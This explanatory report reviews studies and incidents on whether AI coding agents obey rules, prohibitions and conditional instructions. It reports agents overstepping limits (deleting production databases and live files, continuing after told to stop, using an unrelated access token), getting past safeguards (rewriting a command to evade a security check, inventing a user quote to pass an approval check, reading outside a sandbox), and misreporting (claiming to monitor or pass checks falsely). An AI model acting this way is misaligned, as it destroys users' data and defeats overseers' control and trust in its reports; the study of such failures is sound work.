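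For most models in OctoBench, the share of tasks in which they passed every check fell as sessions got longer. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception. Ding and colleagues attribute the decline to fatigue as the context grows. But longer sessions may also involve harder tasks and trigger more rules, which would lower the share even if the agent followed each rule just as reliably.

The researchers also tested contradictory instructions in a separate set of 32 tasks. Depending on the model, agents followed the user's request over the project's documentation in 67% to 96% of cases, and the system prompt over the documentation in 61% to 94%. Models were divided when the user's request conflicted with the system prompt. These results disagree with Harness-IF, where project files tied with user requests and system prompts. Both experiments are small and they used different rules, so the rank of project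 files remains uncertain.

### Rules in real context files

Voria and colleagues studied rules that developers wrote and changes that agents made as part of real projects. They matched 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, from 268 repositories, to the version of the context file in force at the time. They could check a rule only if they had a working script for it and the agent had changed a relevant type of file, which left 2,053 rules, or 13.8% of the candidate instructions.

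On average, agents complied with a rule in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but few rules were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in only some. Part of this split arises because about a quarter of the rules had just one relevant commit, so they could only score 0% or 100%. But when the researchers counted only rules with at least five relevant commits, agents still followed 86.2% of them either every time or never.

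Voria and colleagues conclude that agents tend to follow a given rule either almost always or almost never. Faulty scripts could also produce this pattern. The researchers inspected 94 of their scripts by hand and found that only 71.3% checked the rule correctly. The most common error was to treat an example in the context file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. A script with that error would fail nearly every commit, however well the agent behaved. Other scripts are too lenient and would pass nearly every commit.

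The scripts also checked whole files, not just the lines the agent had changed, so they could count a violation against the agent even if it was there before the agent edited the file.

The researchers never observed what agents would have done without a given rule, and they acknowledge that some compliance may come from the models' default behavior. In an established project, an agent can also pick up a convention by imitating the surrounding code. The 54.4% of rules that agents always kept may therefore include many that had no effect. Some of the 37.3% may have been out of date.

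Copilot averaged 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. The gap between Copilot and Claude Code remained when the researchers dropped rules with little evidence, but the kinds of rules differed between projects using each product. Agents followed rules about implementation details (63.6%) more often than rules about testing (49.2%).

### When following the rules breaks the program

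A program can also fail its tests because the agent did follow the rules. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, asked agents to build the same web service from scratch under increasingly strict requirements. The service had to support 19 operations, such as creating an article or following a user, and 291 automatic checks tested its behaviour. Every task named a web framework, the library that gives such a service its basic structure. Beyond that, the researchers added up to three requirements:

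- a fixed architecture, with the code in four layers;
- a particular database, either PostgreSQL or SQLite;
- a particular library for translating between the program's objects and the database's tables.

Combining these with eight frameworks gave 80 tasks. The researchers tested seven models, including Qwen3-Coder-Next, in one or both of the open-source harnesses Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenHands. To save money, they ran three of the models, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5, on only 16 of the tasks.

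Eight combinations of model and harness passed more than half of the checks when only the framework was fixed. Their average fell by 30 percentage points, from about 78% to 49%, once all three requirements applied. The losses ranged from 13.6 points for GPT-5-mini to 45.5 for Qwen3-Coder-Next, both in OpenHands. GPT-5.2 fell from 78.2% to 49.3% to 27.1% as requirements accumulated, then rose to 48.0% with all three.

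The 30-point loss measures how well the program works, although the phrase "constraint decay" suggests that agents follow fewer rules as more are added. Separate scripts checked whether agents had used the required architecture, database and library, and any run that broke one of these requirements scored zero. Without that penalty, the average loss is still 28 points. The researchers also sorted the 194 failed runs of Qwen3-Coder-Next in Mini-SWE-Agent by main cause. About 1% failed because the agent broke a requirement, and about 71% failed because of logic errors, such as a database query that ran but returned the wrong records.

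These agents mostly built what the developer specified, but built it badly. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points on average, requiring SQLite by 14.3, and requiring the layered architecture by 9.1. The library requirement made almost no difference. A database requirement constrains how the agent does the job and also gives it more to get right. A developer who judged obedience by the test suite would therefore think these agents had disobeyed, when most of them had followed the instructions.

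### Judges, artificial rules and newer models

Harness-IF and OctoBench both depend on language models as judges. In Harness-IF, GPT-5.2 contributed to 86.8% of the verdicts. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge 200 of them, and 116 could be compared. The two judges agreed on 62.1% of those, only slightly more than expected by chance given how often each judge gave each verdict. Some models' pass rates changed by more than 30 points, but large swings are expected with only about ten verdicts per model. In an earlier check of a similar setup, the automatic verdicts matched human ones 69.0% of the time.

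With judges this unreliable, Claude Opus 4.7's score of 85.9% of rules kept means little outside this benchmark. The drop on against-prior rules is better supported because it also appears in the 5,013 verdicts made by ordinary code instead of a judge. In those verdicts, the drop averages 13.1 points and occurs in all twelve models.

OctoBench's three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with no model moving by more than one place. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that the judging is reliable. It suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, but all three judges can make the same mistakes, and GPT-5.1 both wrote the checklists and helped to score them. The judges could also disagree about individual checks and still produce similar averages. Such disagreement matters most for the share of tasks with every check passed, because wrongly marking one check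 as failed makes the whole task count as a failure.

A pack of 25 to 35 rules is fairly realistic, since Voria and colleagues found an average of 24 candidate instructions in each real context file. The selection of tasks is a bigger concern. Huang and colleagues picked their 60 items from 80 partly because they separated the models well, and an item that every model handles perfectly can't do that. This may make agents look worse than they are in everyday work. OctoBench has a possible conflict of interest, since some of the researchers work at MiniMax, whose M2.1 model came second. Harness-IF comes from ByteDance, but ByteDance's own model finished eleventh out of twelve.

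By October 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models than any tested here, so these scores may not hold for current models. In OctoBench's one direct comparison between a model and its successor, MiniMax-M2.1 passed only 3.5 percentage points more of the individual checks than MiniMax-M2, but it passed every check in 18.2% of tasks, up from 9.8%. If newer models have improved in the same way, a modest gain in average compliance could mean far more sessions in which the agent breaks no rules.

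## Do agents obey when told not to do something?

Benchmarks usually group prohibitions with other rules. Harness-IF comes closest to separating them, and the agents it tested broke rules slightly more often by doing too little than by doing too much. So prohibitions don't seem harder to follow on average, but they differ from other instructions in ways the average doesn't show.

A prohibition such as "Do not touch the tests" applies for the rest of the session, so the agent could break it with any later tool call, whereas an instruction to add a test is complete once the agent has added it. If an agent had a 99.9% chance of obeying a prohibition at each step, and the steps were independent, it would break the prohibition in about one in ten 100-step sessions.

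Keeping a ban also leaves no trace in the files, so developers mostly get evidence about a prohibition when the agent breaks it.

A prohibition also has to name what it forbids. "Do not delete the production database" puts the words "delete the production database" into the model's context, where they can influence its output. Researchers have tested whether naming something makes a model more likely to produce it, but mostly with words in short answers and rarely with code.

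### Files, commands, additions and stopping

A ban on changing a file is fairly clear, and a harness can enforce it by rejecting edits to that file. An agent can still change the file indirectly, for example through a script or a link from another folder.

A ban on running a command is harder to define, because many commands have the same effect. An agent told not to use `rm`, the Unix command for deleting files, can delete them with a Python script instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a related case. A malfunctioning security check was blocking all the agent's version-control commands, so Fable 5.1 rewrote a routine command to stop the check from recognising it. Another safeguard blocked the rewritten command. Among the outputs Anthropic monitored inside the company, it found that the model worked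 around restrictions in fewer than 0.01%.

Developers write many such bans into context files without any technical control to enforce them. An earlier study found that 14.8% of 2,303 context files contained security-related content. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), which cites that study, starts from those security rules and examines which ones Claude Code could enforce through a permission setting or another built-in control.

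Developers can also forbid additions without using the word "not". *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents on twenty small repositories, with and without a rules file. One rule in the file required agents to do exactly what the task asks. Another required them to add idempotency keys, labels that let a service recognise a repeated request and avoid processing it twice. The two rules conflicted on these tasks. Three agents kept to the task, but OpenAI's Codex CLI added the keys and lost a third of its score on hidden tests. Across all four agents, the pass rate was 98.2% without the file and 90.9% with it. Excluding Codex CLI, the gap was 1.3 points. Codex CLI broke the implied ban on extras because it obeyed another written rule, so it would be misleading to call it disobedient.

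A developer can also forbid an agent to continue past a set limit. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026), researchers ran Claude Code in a loop where one agent writes and another reviews, and their prompt limited each phase to 30 iterations. Writing phases frequently exceeded the limit, and one reached 67. CodeScribe, a specialised tool, ran a similar loop but enforced the limit in its own code, and no phase exceeded it. The researchers tested the prompted limit in only three runs, compared with eight for CodeScribe. With the prompted limit, the agent also had to keep count, so some overruns may have been counting errors.

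### Does "do not" backfire?

Language models have long had trouble with negation. As Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Kassner and Schütze showed in 2020 that models often failed to distinguish a statement from its negation in fill-in-the-blank tests. Later researchers found similar weaknesses in larger models. In 2024, Rezaei and Blanco reported that rephrasing negated text in affirmative terms could improve results. These studies mostly tested whether models understand negation, but a model can understand a prohibition and still violate it.

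Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested bans directly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Each of 2,500 prompts had one obvious single-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana measured the probability P₀ that the model would give that word when nothing forbade it. Rana then added the line "Do not use the word" followed by the answer, and drew 16 replies to each prompt. The following curve fits the 40,000 replies:

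probability of using the forbidden word = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P₀)

P₀ is the probability that the model would have used a word if it hadn't been forbidden. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of replies when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when P₀ was 0.8 or more. The logistic curve gives similar rates, about 5% for a word the model would never have used and about 45% for one it would always have used.

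The ban reduced use of words the model was likely to say, from at least 80% to 44%, but had almost no average effect on words it was unlikely to say (P₀ below 0.2). For these unlikely words, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.02 on average in the 942 cases where the model complied, and raised it by 0.41 in the 62 where it failed. In a few cases, the ban seems to have made an unlikely word likely.

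This kind of backfiring doesn't explain most failures. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. Rana concludes that in most failures the suppression never takes effect in the model's last few layers.

The experiment is an extreme case because the ban rules out the only natural answer, whereas an agent told not to edit the tests usually has something else useful to do. Rana also compared a ban with no ban, so the results don't show whether a positive instruction would have worked better.

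Zhan and colleagues compared positive and negative wordings of the same demand. They wrote 100 short tasks, each with a target length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and tested thirteen models three times on each wording. A program counted the words in each reply. The table shows results for eleven models because the researchers left out two Gemini models whose saved outputs almost always failed. The wordings shown use a target of eight words.

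| Wording | Replies of the right length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly eight words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly eight words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly eight words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than eight words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than eight words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight. | 28.9% |

The plain "do not" wording lowered compliance by about ten points, but two other negative wordings did about as well as the positive one. Of the six wordings, only the three best contain the phrase "exactly eight words". The pattern also appears in a control test on nine models, where all but one of the wordings were positive. Compliance was 54.9% for the original instruction and 48.2% for a longer one that kept the phrase. It fell to 36.7% for the positive wording "The total number of words in your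 answer should be exactly eight" and to 33.8% for the negative wording "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". Stating the wanted result in a familiar phrase may help, whether or not the sentence is negative. Zhan and colleagues are more cautious and attribute the differences to a mixture of length, word order and negation.

Five human annotators judged the wordings and recognised each one as a demand for an exact number of words at least 90% of the time.

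A related test asked models to use a given keyword exactly once. Six models complied in 77.4% of replies when the instruction was worded positively, 55.3% when it used "do not" and 44.3% when it used "avoid". Most failures left the keyword out, whereas overuse would be expected if naming a word in a ban made models repeat it. Across seven models, the share of replies without the keyword rose from 22.8% with positive wording to 58.9% with "avoid" wording, as if the instruction had banned the word altogether.

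Wording still affects how well current models comply, but negative wording doesn't consistently make them do worse. The thirteen models tested included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first on the length task when the instruction was positive and fifth when it was "Use no word count except" followed by the number. In the keyword test, negative wording barely changed Claude Haiku 4.5's results and slightly improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's, while GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini did much worse. But when the task allowed any length from 8 to 12 words, Haiku's compliance differed by 24.3 points between its best and worst wordings. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off, and coding agents that reason before acting may be less sensitive to wording.

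There is little evidence for coding. The nearest test asked six models to return only JSON (a text format that programs use to exchange data) with a fixed set of fields. Here the order reversed, with 13.1% of replies passing under positive wording, 16.1% under "do not" and 20.6% under "avoid". Harness-IF tests coding agents, but Huang and colleagues rephrased each rule to suit where it appeared, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of wording. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that coding agents did worse with written guidelines than without them in several categories of boundary violation. The paper attributes this apparent backfiring to a mismatch between careful guidelines and coarse editing tools. None of this supports telling developers that "do not edit the tests" makes an agent more likely to edit them.

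### A code freeze and a folder of links

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He said he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may make changes. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database. Nolan's Fortune article, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025), covers the deletion and the response of Replit's chief executive. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the deletion as incident 1152.

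In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repairs caused no problems. For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a testing environment that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. When the agent cleaned out the old environment, the deletion followed the junctions and removed those live files.

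The cleanup deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes. The agent had meant to delete only about 7,300 of them, and the other 48,218 were live. The cleanup also destroyed the contents and history stored in the project's Git repository, which developers normally use to restore old versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not recover the files' contents.

Both agents broke an explicit ban, but they appear to have failed in different ways. By Lemkin's account, the Replit agent took an action that the freeze plainly covered. Claude Code worked on copies as instructed until it ran a deletion that affected more than it expected. The developer had banned any change to the live files, so to comply, the agent had to predict what its command would do. Stronger wording would probably not have helped, because the agent didn't realise it was about to change the live files.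 Checking where each folder pointed would have helped, as would a backup that the agent couldn't access.

The public evidence for each incident is weak. The Replit account depends largely on Lemkin's posts and screenshots, and chat screenshots can't show whether the freeze instruction was still in the model's input when it issued the command. The Claude Code account comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar doesn't say who traced the deletion to the junctions, but anyone could test that explanation by repeating the cleanup on dummy folders.

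### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

News coverage emphasized the Replit agent's confession. SFist (2025) reports that in Lemkin's screenshots, the agent said it "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". The agent had no reliable way of knowing its own motive, so these phrases are not reliable evidence of why it acted.

When a user asks why the agent did something, a new call to the model generates the answer from the conversation so far. The conversation includes the commands the agent ran and any reasoning text the harness kept, but no record of the computation that produced those commands. The model therefore gives an explanation that fits the conversation, such as "I panicked", which a person might say in that position.

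Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already stated what the agent had done and why it was wrong, so the agent could agree without knowing what caused the deletion.

The agent also told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion, which was apparently wrong. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. If an agent gets a documented feature of its own product wrong, its account of its motives deserves little weight.

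Other research finds similar gaps between agents' reports and their logs. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) compares what models say about their working methods with records of their tool calls. Models complied with 97% of instructions about keeping an audit trail, but with only 0% to 4% of instructions about how to read files or mask private data. *The Compliance Gap* argues that no one can reliably detect this noncompliance from the models' words alone. In *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark for building web applications from designs, an agent wrote a script to check its work. The script stopped early because a program it needed was missing, yet the agent's final message reported successful login and page checks.

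It isn't always clear whether an agent's report is false. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Codex CLI completed 36 steps with the rules file. In 11 of them, it reported that all tests passed, although it passed fewer than half of the hidden tests. It couldn't see the hidden tests, so its report may have been true of its own tests.

An agent's report of what it did is still useful, because a developer can check it. Claude Code told its user, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something", and files were indeed missing. A log doesn't provide the same kind of check on an agent's claim that it panicked.

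### Corrections that don't last

Users often prohibit something only after an agent has done it, so the prohibition acts as a correction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 labels a case "ignored correction" when the model repeats a behaviour despite an existing correction in a memory file, in CLAUDE.md or in repeated feedback from the user. Anthropic's staff flagged problems by hand in about 5,600 sessions of internal use, and the company published five examples, three of them with this label.

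In the clearest case, a user asked Claude to watch several proposed code changes and fix any failing checks until the changes were ready to merge. Claude repeatedly said it was watching them when the helper agent it had assigned had stopped or when no helper was running. After the second correction, Claude wrote itself a rule about proper monitoring in a memory file, then broke it several times. More than a thousand turns later, the user asked whether it was really watching, and Claude admitted that it wasn't.

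In another example, Claude kept proposing the same function to fix a problem with access permissions. The user explained that the function needed a list that nobody had yet assembled. Claude agreed, then used the function again in its sample code, in a diagram and in its final explanation. The third example fits the label less well, because the published extract shows no earlier correction that Claude could have ignored. Claude left a feature out of one screen because of a false assumption, and when the user asked why, it investigated and admitted the error.

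These examples show that the failure happens but not how often. Anthropic collected them to show where the model falls short of a human researcher, and the system card doesn't include a count of the corrections that Claude followed. The company describes the failures as similar in type and magnitude to those of earlier models.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often agents respect users' preferences. It drew 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a user's correction from 32 long coding sessions, and turned some of them into 19 new tasks with 29 checks. Six models met 31.6% of the preferences when nobody told them the rules, and only 55.0% when the full list of rules was in their context.

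Giving agents only the relevant rules didn't improve compliance, which was 54.0%. Compliance reached 70.1% when a separate checker compared the agent's behaviour with each rule. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated it in its plan but didn't follow it. Agents probably comply more often in ordinary work, because the tasks come from cases where agents had already gone wrong. The rates are also imprecise because they're based on only 29 checks.

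In a November 2026 brief on coding agents that ignore their users, the consultant Markus Brinsa collected evidence of this kind (Brinsa, 2026, *Fact Brief*). His most striking numbers come from the study of 20,574 sessions, whose low figure for self-correction leaves out most mistakes that agents catch themselves. In the minority of episodes with a clear resolution, agents usually fixed the problem after the developer objected, which does not fit well with the idea that agents ignore correction.

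Brinsa also borrows the term "contextual stubbornness" from He, Xu and colleagues' *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), where it means keeping an earlier answer when relevant information in the context warrants a change. Their experiment tested five open models on general-knowledge questions and involved no coding. In one condition, a passage supported one answer and the user insisted on a different, wrong one. An unmodified model gave the passage's answer in 44.0% of cases and the user's in 22.5%.

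The researchers counted agreement with the user as a failure because the user had offered no evidence. They had also altered the passages to contradict what the models had learned, so a "stubborn" model often kept a true answer. The experiment measures whether models give a text more weight than a user's unsupported claim. A developer who says "stop using that function" is giving an instruction, which the agent should follow without asking for evidence.

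### Telling an agent to stop

TechRadar reports that in February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued after she told it to stop. OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent, not one built for coding.

A typed order to stop may fail even when the model would obey it, because the model receives new messages only at its next call. Typing "stop" therefore can't halt a command that is already running. A harness can offer a more direct control, such as a key that ends the agent loop or kills the command. In the Claude Code incident, the deletion took little more than 100 seconds and the agent's warning came afterwards, so the developer had almost no time to intervene.

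### Anthropic's own audit of ignored constraints

Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 ignores explicit constraints less than the company's previously released models. The finding comes from an automated behavioural audit, in which Anthropic tests its models in interactive scenarios and looks for unwanted behaviour. The card's summary doesn't give a rate, so a reader of the summary can't tell how often Mythos 5.1 or the earlier models ignore constraints.

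Anthropic tested its own model, chose the scenarios and decided what to publish. A second Claude model reviewed a draft of the assessment and judged it accurate, but this is hardly an independent check. Anthropic does disclose results that count against the model. In the same audit, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more likely than Claude Opus 5 to bypass required human approval. Monitoring of internal use also found that Fable 5.1 had made up a quote from its user to get past a check requiring explicit approval for a deletion.

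The audit also has gaps where developers most need evidence about prohibitions. Anthropic acknowledges that it covered very long tasks and multi-agent scenarios relatively thinly, and a ban is more likely to fail the longer an agent has to follow it. The tests mostly used the model in a variety of harnesses rather than focusing on products such as Claude Code. Anthropic also notes that outside evaluators, not its own evaluations, caught several recent incidents, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside the test's isolated environment.

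## Do agents follow instructions that depend on a condition?

"If you need a new dependency, ask first" is less strict than a ban on new dependencies, but the agent has to work out when it applies. Studies disagree about whether this makes conditional rules harder to follow. In Harness-IF, agents followed conditional rules slightly more often than plain commands. In AgentIF, an older benchmark, models did far worse on conditional rules than on plain ones.

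### Four steps, and how each can fail

To follow a conditional instruction, an agent has to:

- keep the rule in mind until it matters;
- notice that the condition holds;
- take the required action;
- stop applying the rule when the condition ends.

Suppose the developer of parser.py types the dependency rule at the start of a session, and the agent opens thirty files before it considers using a library. If the harness has compacted the conversation by then, the summary may omit the rule or reduce it to a note that the user is cautious about dependencies, without the instruction to ask.

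The agent can also fail to notice that the rule in its context applies. For example, it might write code that uses a date library, see the program fail because the library is missing, and treat installing it as an ordinary repair. Or it might run a setup script that installs a library as a side effect. The word "need" is also open to interpretation, since an agent could handle the dates with twenty lines of its own code.

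An agent that recognises the condition can still act wrongly, for example by asking "Shall I install it?" and issuing the install command in the same turn.

The condition ends for a library once the developer approves it. An agent that asks again before using the same library in a second file is applying the rule for too long. The agent still has to remember the rule because it may later need a different library.

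The opposite error is to ask when the condition has not been met, for instance before using a date module that comes with Python. A needless question is usually a minor interruption, but it can stall a session for hours if the developer has left the agent to work alone.

A compliance rate doesn't count these needless questions because it covers only the cases where the rule applied, so an agent that asked in every task would score 100%. In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, 10 require a new dependency. If the agent asks in 9 of those and in 18 of the other 90, its compliance rate is 90%, but two-thirds of its questions are unnecessary.

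### Triggers, permissions and exceptions

The instruction "If a test fails, stop" is a trigger, which means the agent can keep working until the event occurs. The main risk is that the agent misses the event. If it doesn't run the tests, it won't find out that one fails, and it can carry on without clearly breaking the rule. A developer who relies on this trigger therefore also has to tell the agent to run the tests.

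Under a permission such as "publish only after I approve", the agent may not publish until the developer says yes. It has to recognise what counts as approval and work out how much the approval covers.

Some prohibitions include an exception, such as "never delete a branch unless I ask". (A branch is a separate line of work in a project's history.) A request lifts the ban for one case, and the ban otherwise stays in force. "Delete the old-login branch" is clearly such a request, but "Tidy up the repository" only might be, and an agent that deletes branches in response to it has decided for itself that the exception applies.

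Agents can also stretch one approval to cover later actions. Suppose the agent asks whether it may install a date library and the developer replies "Yes, go ahead". An hour later, the agent wants another library for time zones. The earlier "yes" is still in the conversation, and nothing marks it as used up, so the agent might take it as permission to install the second library too. It might also take it as permission to upgrade the project's existing libraries so that the new one works, or to repeat the installation on the live website.

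Compaction can make this worse. If the user approved one library but the summary records that "the user approved new dependencies", a single approval has become general permission. Developers can reduce the risk by stating the limit in the reply: "Yes, this library only. Ask again for anything else." Anthropic reports in its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that monitoring found rare cases of the model overstating what the user had authorised.

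### How AgentIF tests conditional rules

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from the system prompts of 50 real agent applications. Forty came from GitHub, including those of Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus, and ten came from agents in industrial use. GPT-4o wrote about 20 user requests for each application, and people rewrote them to resemble real ones. Each of the benchmark's 707 instructions combines a system prompt with one request. The instructions average 1,723 words, and the longest has 15,630.

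GPT-4o then listed the rules in each block of the instructions, and people checked them against the original text. This produced 8,415 rules, an average of 11.9 per instruction. Some are plain, some are conditional, and some are only implied by an example of the desired output.

To score a conditional rule, the benchmark first checks whether the condition held. For the rule "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword paper", it checks the length of the response and looks for the keyword only if the response exceeds 100 words. Otherwise, the rule doesn't count toward the score. A script, a language model or both do the checking, depending on the rule.

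All fifteen models did worse on conditional rules, by 13.4 to 24.0 percentage points. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Plain rules kept | Conditional rules kept | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 37.5% | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 35.1% | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.5% | 41.1% | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.3% | 36.9% | 20.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1% | 41.4% | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 13.4 |

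The weakness on conditional rules is hard to see in the overall scores. o1-mini, for example, kept 59.8% of all rules, the same as its score for plain rules alone. This is because models did well on rules implied by examples, and conditional rules made up only about a tenth of the verdicts, judging by how the separate scores combine. No model kept every rule in more than 27.2% of instructions.

Qi and colleagues also tested why models broke conditional rules. They took the rules that four of the models had broken, removed the conditions so that the rules always applied, and ran the models again. If a model now complied, the researchers concluded that it had originally misjudged the condition. Misjudged conditions accounted for more than 30% of the failures. In the rest, the model broke the rule even without the condition.

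Misjudged conditions could explain most of the gap. o1-mini followed 37.5% of the conditional rules, and correcting 30% of its failures would raise that to about 56%, close to its score on plain rules. But the experiment may overstate how many failures come from misjudged conditions, because rewriting a rule as a plain command can also make it more prominent, and some models might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

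The conditional scores may also reflect more than the models' ability to follow conditions. When a rule was clearly meant for one kind of response but the prompt didn't say so, GPT-4o was instructed to infer the missing condition and label the rule conditional. The tested models saw the original prompt, which may have contained no "if". GPT-4o also judged the rules that a script couldn't check, although the same version of the model followed only 35.1% of conditional rules when it was tested. If the judge wrongly decided that a condition held, a model that had correctly ignored the rule would lose the point.

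AgentIF provides little evidence about long coding sessions because it scores the response to a single instruction. The model never receives an approval partway through, and it doesn't have to keep following a rule across hundreds of tool calls. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *SEIF* (2026), a paper on a training method for instruction following, includes it as one of six test sets.

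*ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of text output, reports that models still struggle with rules that apply to only part of a response, such as the sentences that contain a certain keyword. Those rules pick out a piece of text, whereas a coding agent usually has to recognise the point in its work when a rule applies.

### Conditional rules in software projects

Two benchmarks from 2026 test coding agents on the rules that open-source projects set for contributors. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) turned the documentation of twelve projects into 823 automatic checks. They split every rule into a condition and a required behaviour. For the rule "Keep the first line 71 characters or less", the condition is that the agent makes a commit, and the required behaviour is keeping the first line of the commit message within that limit.

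Four models in two harnesses each attempted 500 tasks based on real bug reports. About a quarter of a project's rules applied in a typical run. When given a link to the documentation and told to consult it, the agents followed between 51.8% and 63.8% of the rules that applied, depending on the model and harness. In one run, an agent fixed a bug in Django, a web framework, and passed every test, but it broke Django's rule requiring a particular form of check when a test expects a true-or-false value.

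Many of these failures may have happened because the agent never read the rule. Agents searched for the project's policies in only 28.9% of runs, although they had been told to look. When the researchers collected the rules in one local file and told agents to read it, compliance rose by 8.75 points on average. Agents still broke about a third of the applicable rules, so failing to find the rules was only part of the problem.

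About half of the violations (50.3%) happened before the agent packaged its final commit, for example when it ran the tests the wrong way. The scores don't isolate conditional instructions, though, because Dang and colleagues rewrote ordinary requirements as conditions too. Some errors also come from the checks. Two software engineers reviewed 150 of the checks and accepted 87.2%.

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) comes closer to testing a permission. Some projects require a human to do a particular step, such as writing the fix or opening the pull request (a proposal to add a change to the project). An agent complied if it left that step to a person. The four agents used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

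None of them did so in any of the 37 valid runs. But each agent had only nine or ten runs, and zero out of nine is compatible with a true rate as high as 33.6%.

It is also unclear how many of these agents had the rule in their context. Across the benchmark, agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, but that count excludes projects whose rule was in a file that the harness loads automatically. Many of the rules about human steps were probably in such files. The researchers didn't test reminders or quotations of the rule where it loaded automatically, which would explain why they couldn't estimate the effect of either for these rules. The user's request may also have conflicted with the rule. The project's maintainers wanted a human to take the step, but the user had asked the agent to fix the issue, which an agent could read as approval.

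After each failed run, the agent received one message that named the rule and asked it to correct its work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then complied in three of its nine runs, but the other agents didn't comply in any of their 28. The same kind of message worked far better for rules that required checks before submission, where agents ran the missing checks in 58 of 62 cases.

Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that add to their work more readily than instructions that undo it. The results fit that explanation, but the correction came after the agent had already taken the step, so it tested whether the agent would give up finished work rather than whether it would ask first.

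### Did PocketOS's rule cover the deletion?

On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.

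The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to send a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to control the service. Railway didn't ask for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups on the same volume. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the lost data has since been restored.

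When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule to "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. The rule's examples were a forced push and a hard reset, which can both discard work. The rule as quoted didn't cover the deletion, which was a request to Railway's API and didn't involve Git. The incident therefore doesn't show an agent ignoring the condition in a clear rule, although news coverage makes it look that way.

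The rule's purpose did cover the deletion, since someone who doesn't want an agent to discard code without being asked presumably doesn't want it to delete a customer database either. The exception clearly didn't apply, because Crane and the agent both said that nobody had asked for a deletion. The failure therefore concerns how far the ban reached, and is little evidence of whether agents can recognise a valid exception.

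The agent also quoted a much broader rule against guessing, and admitted it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That rule would cover the deletion, but it is so general that an agent can easily fail to notice when it applies. Both quotations come from the agent's own later account. Crane says they are consistent with Cursor's documented system prompt and his project's rules, so the quoted wording is more credible than the agent's explanation of why it acted.

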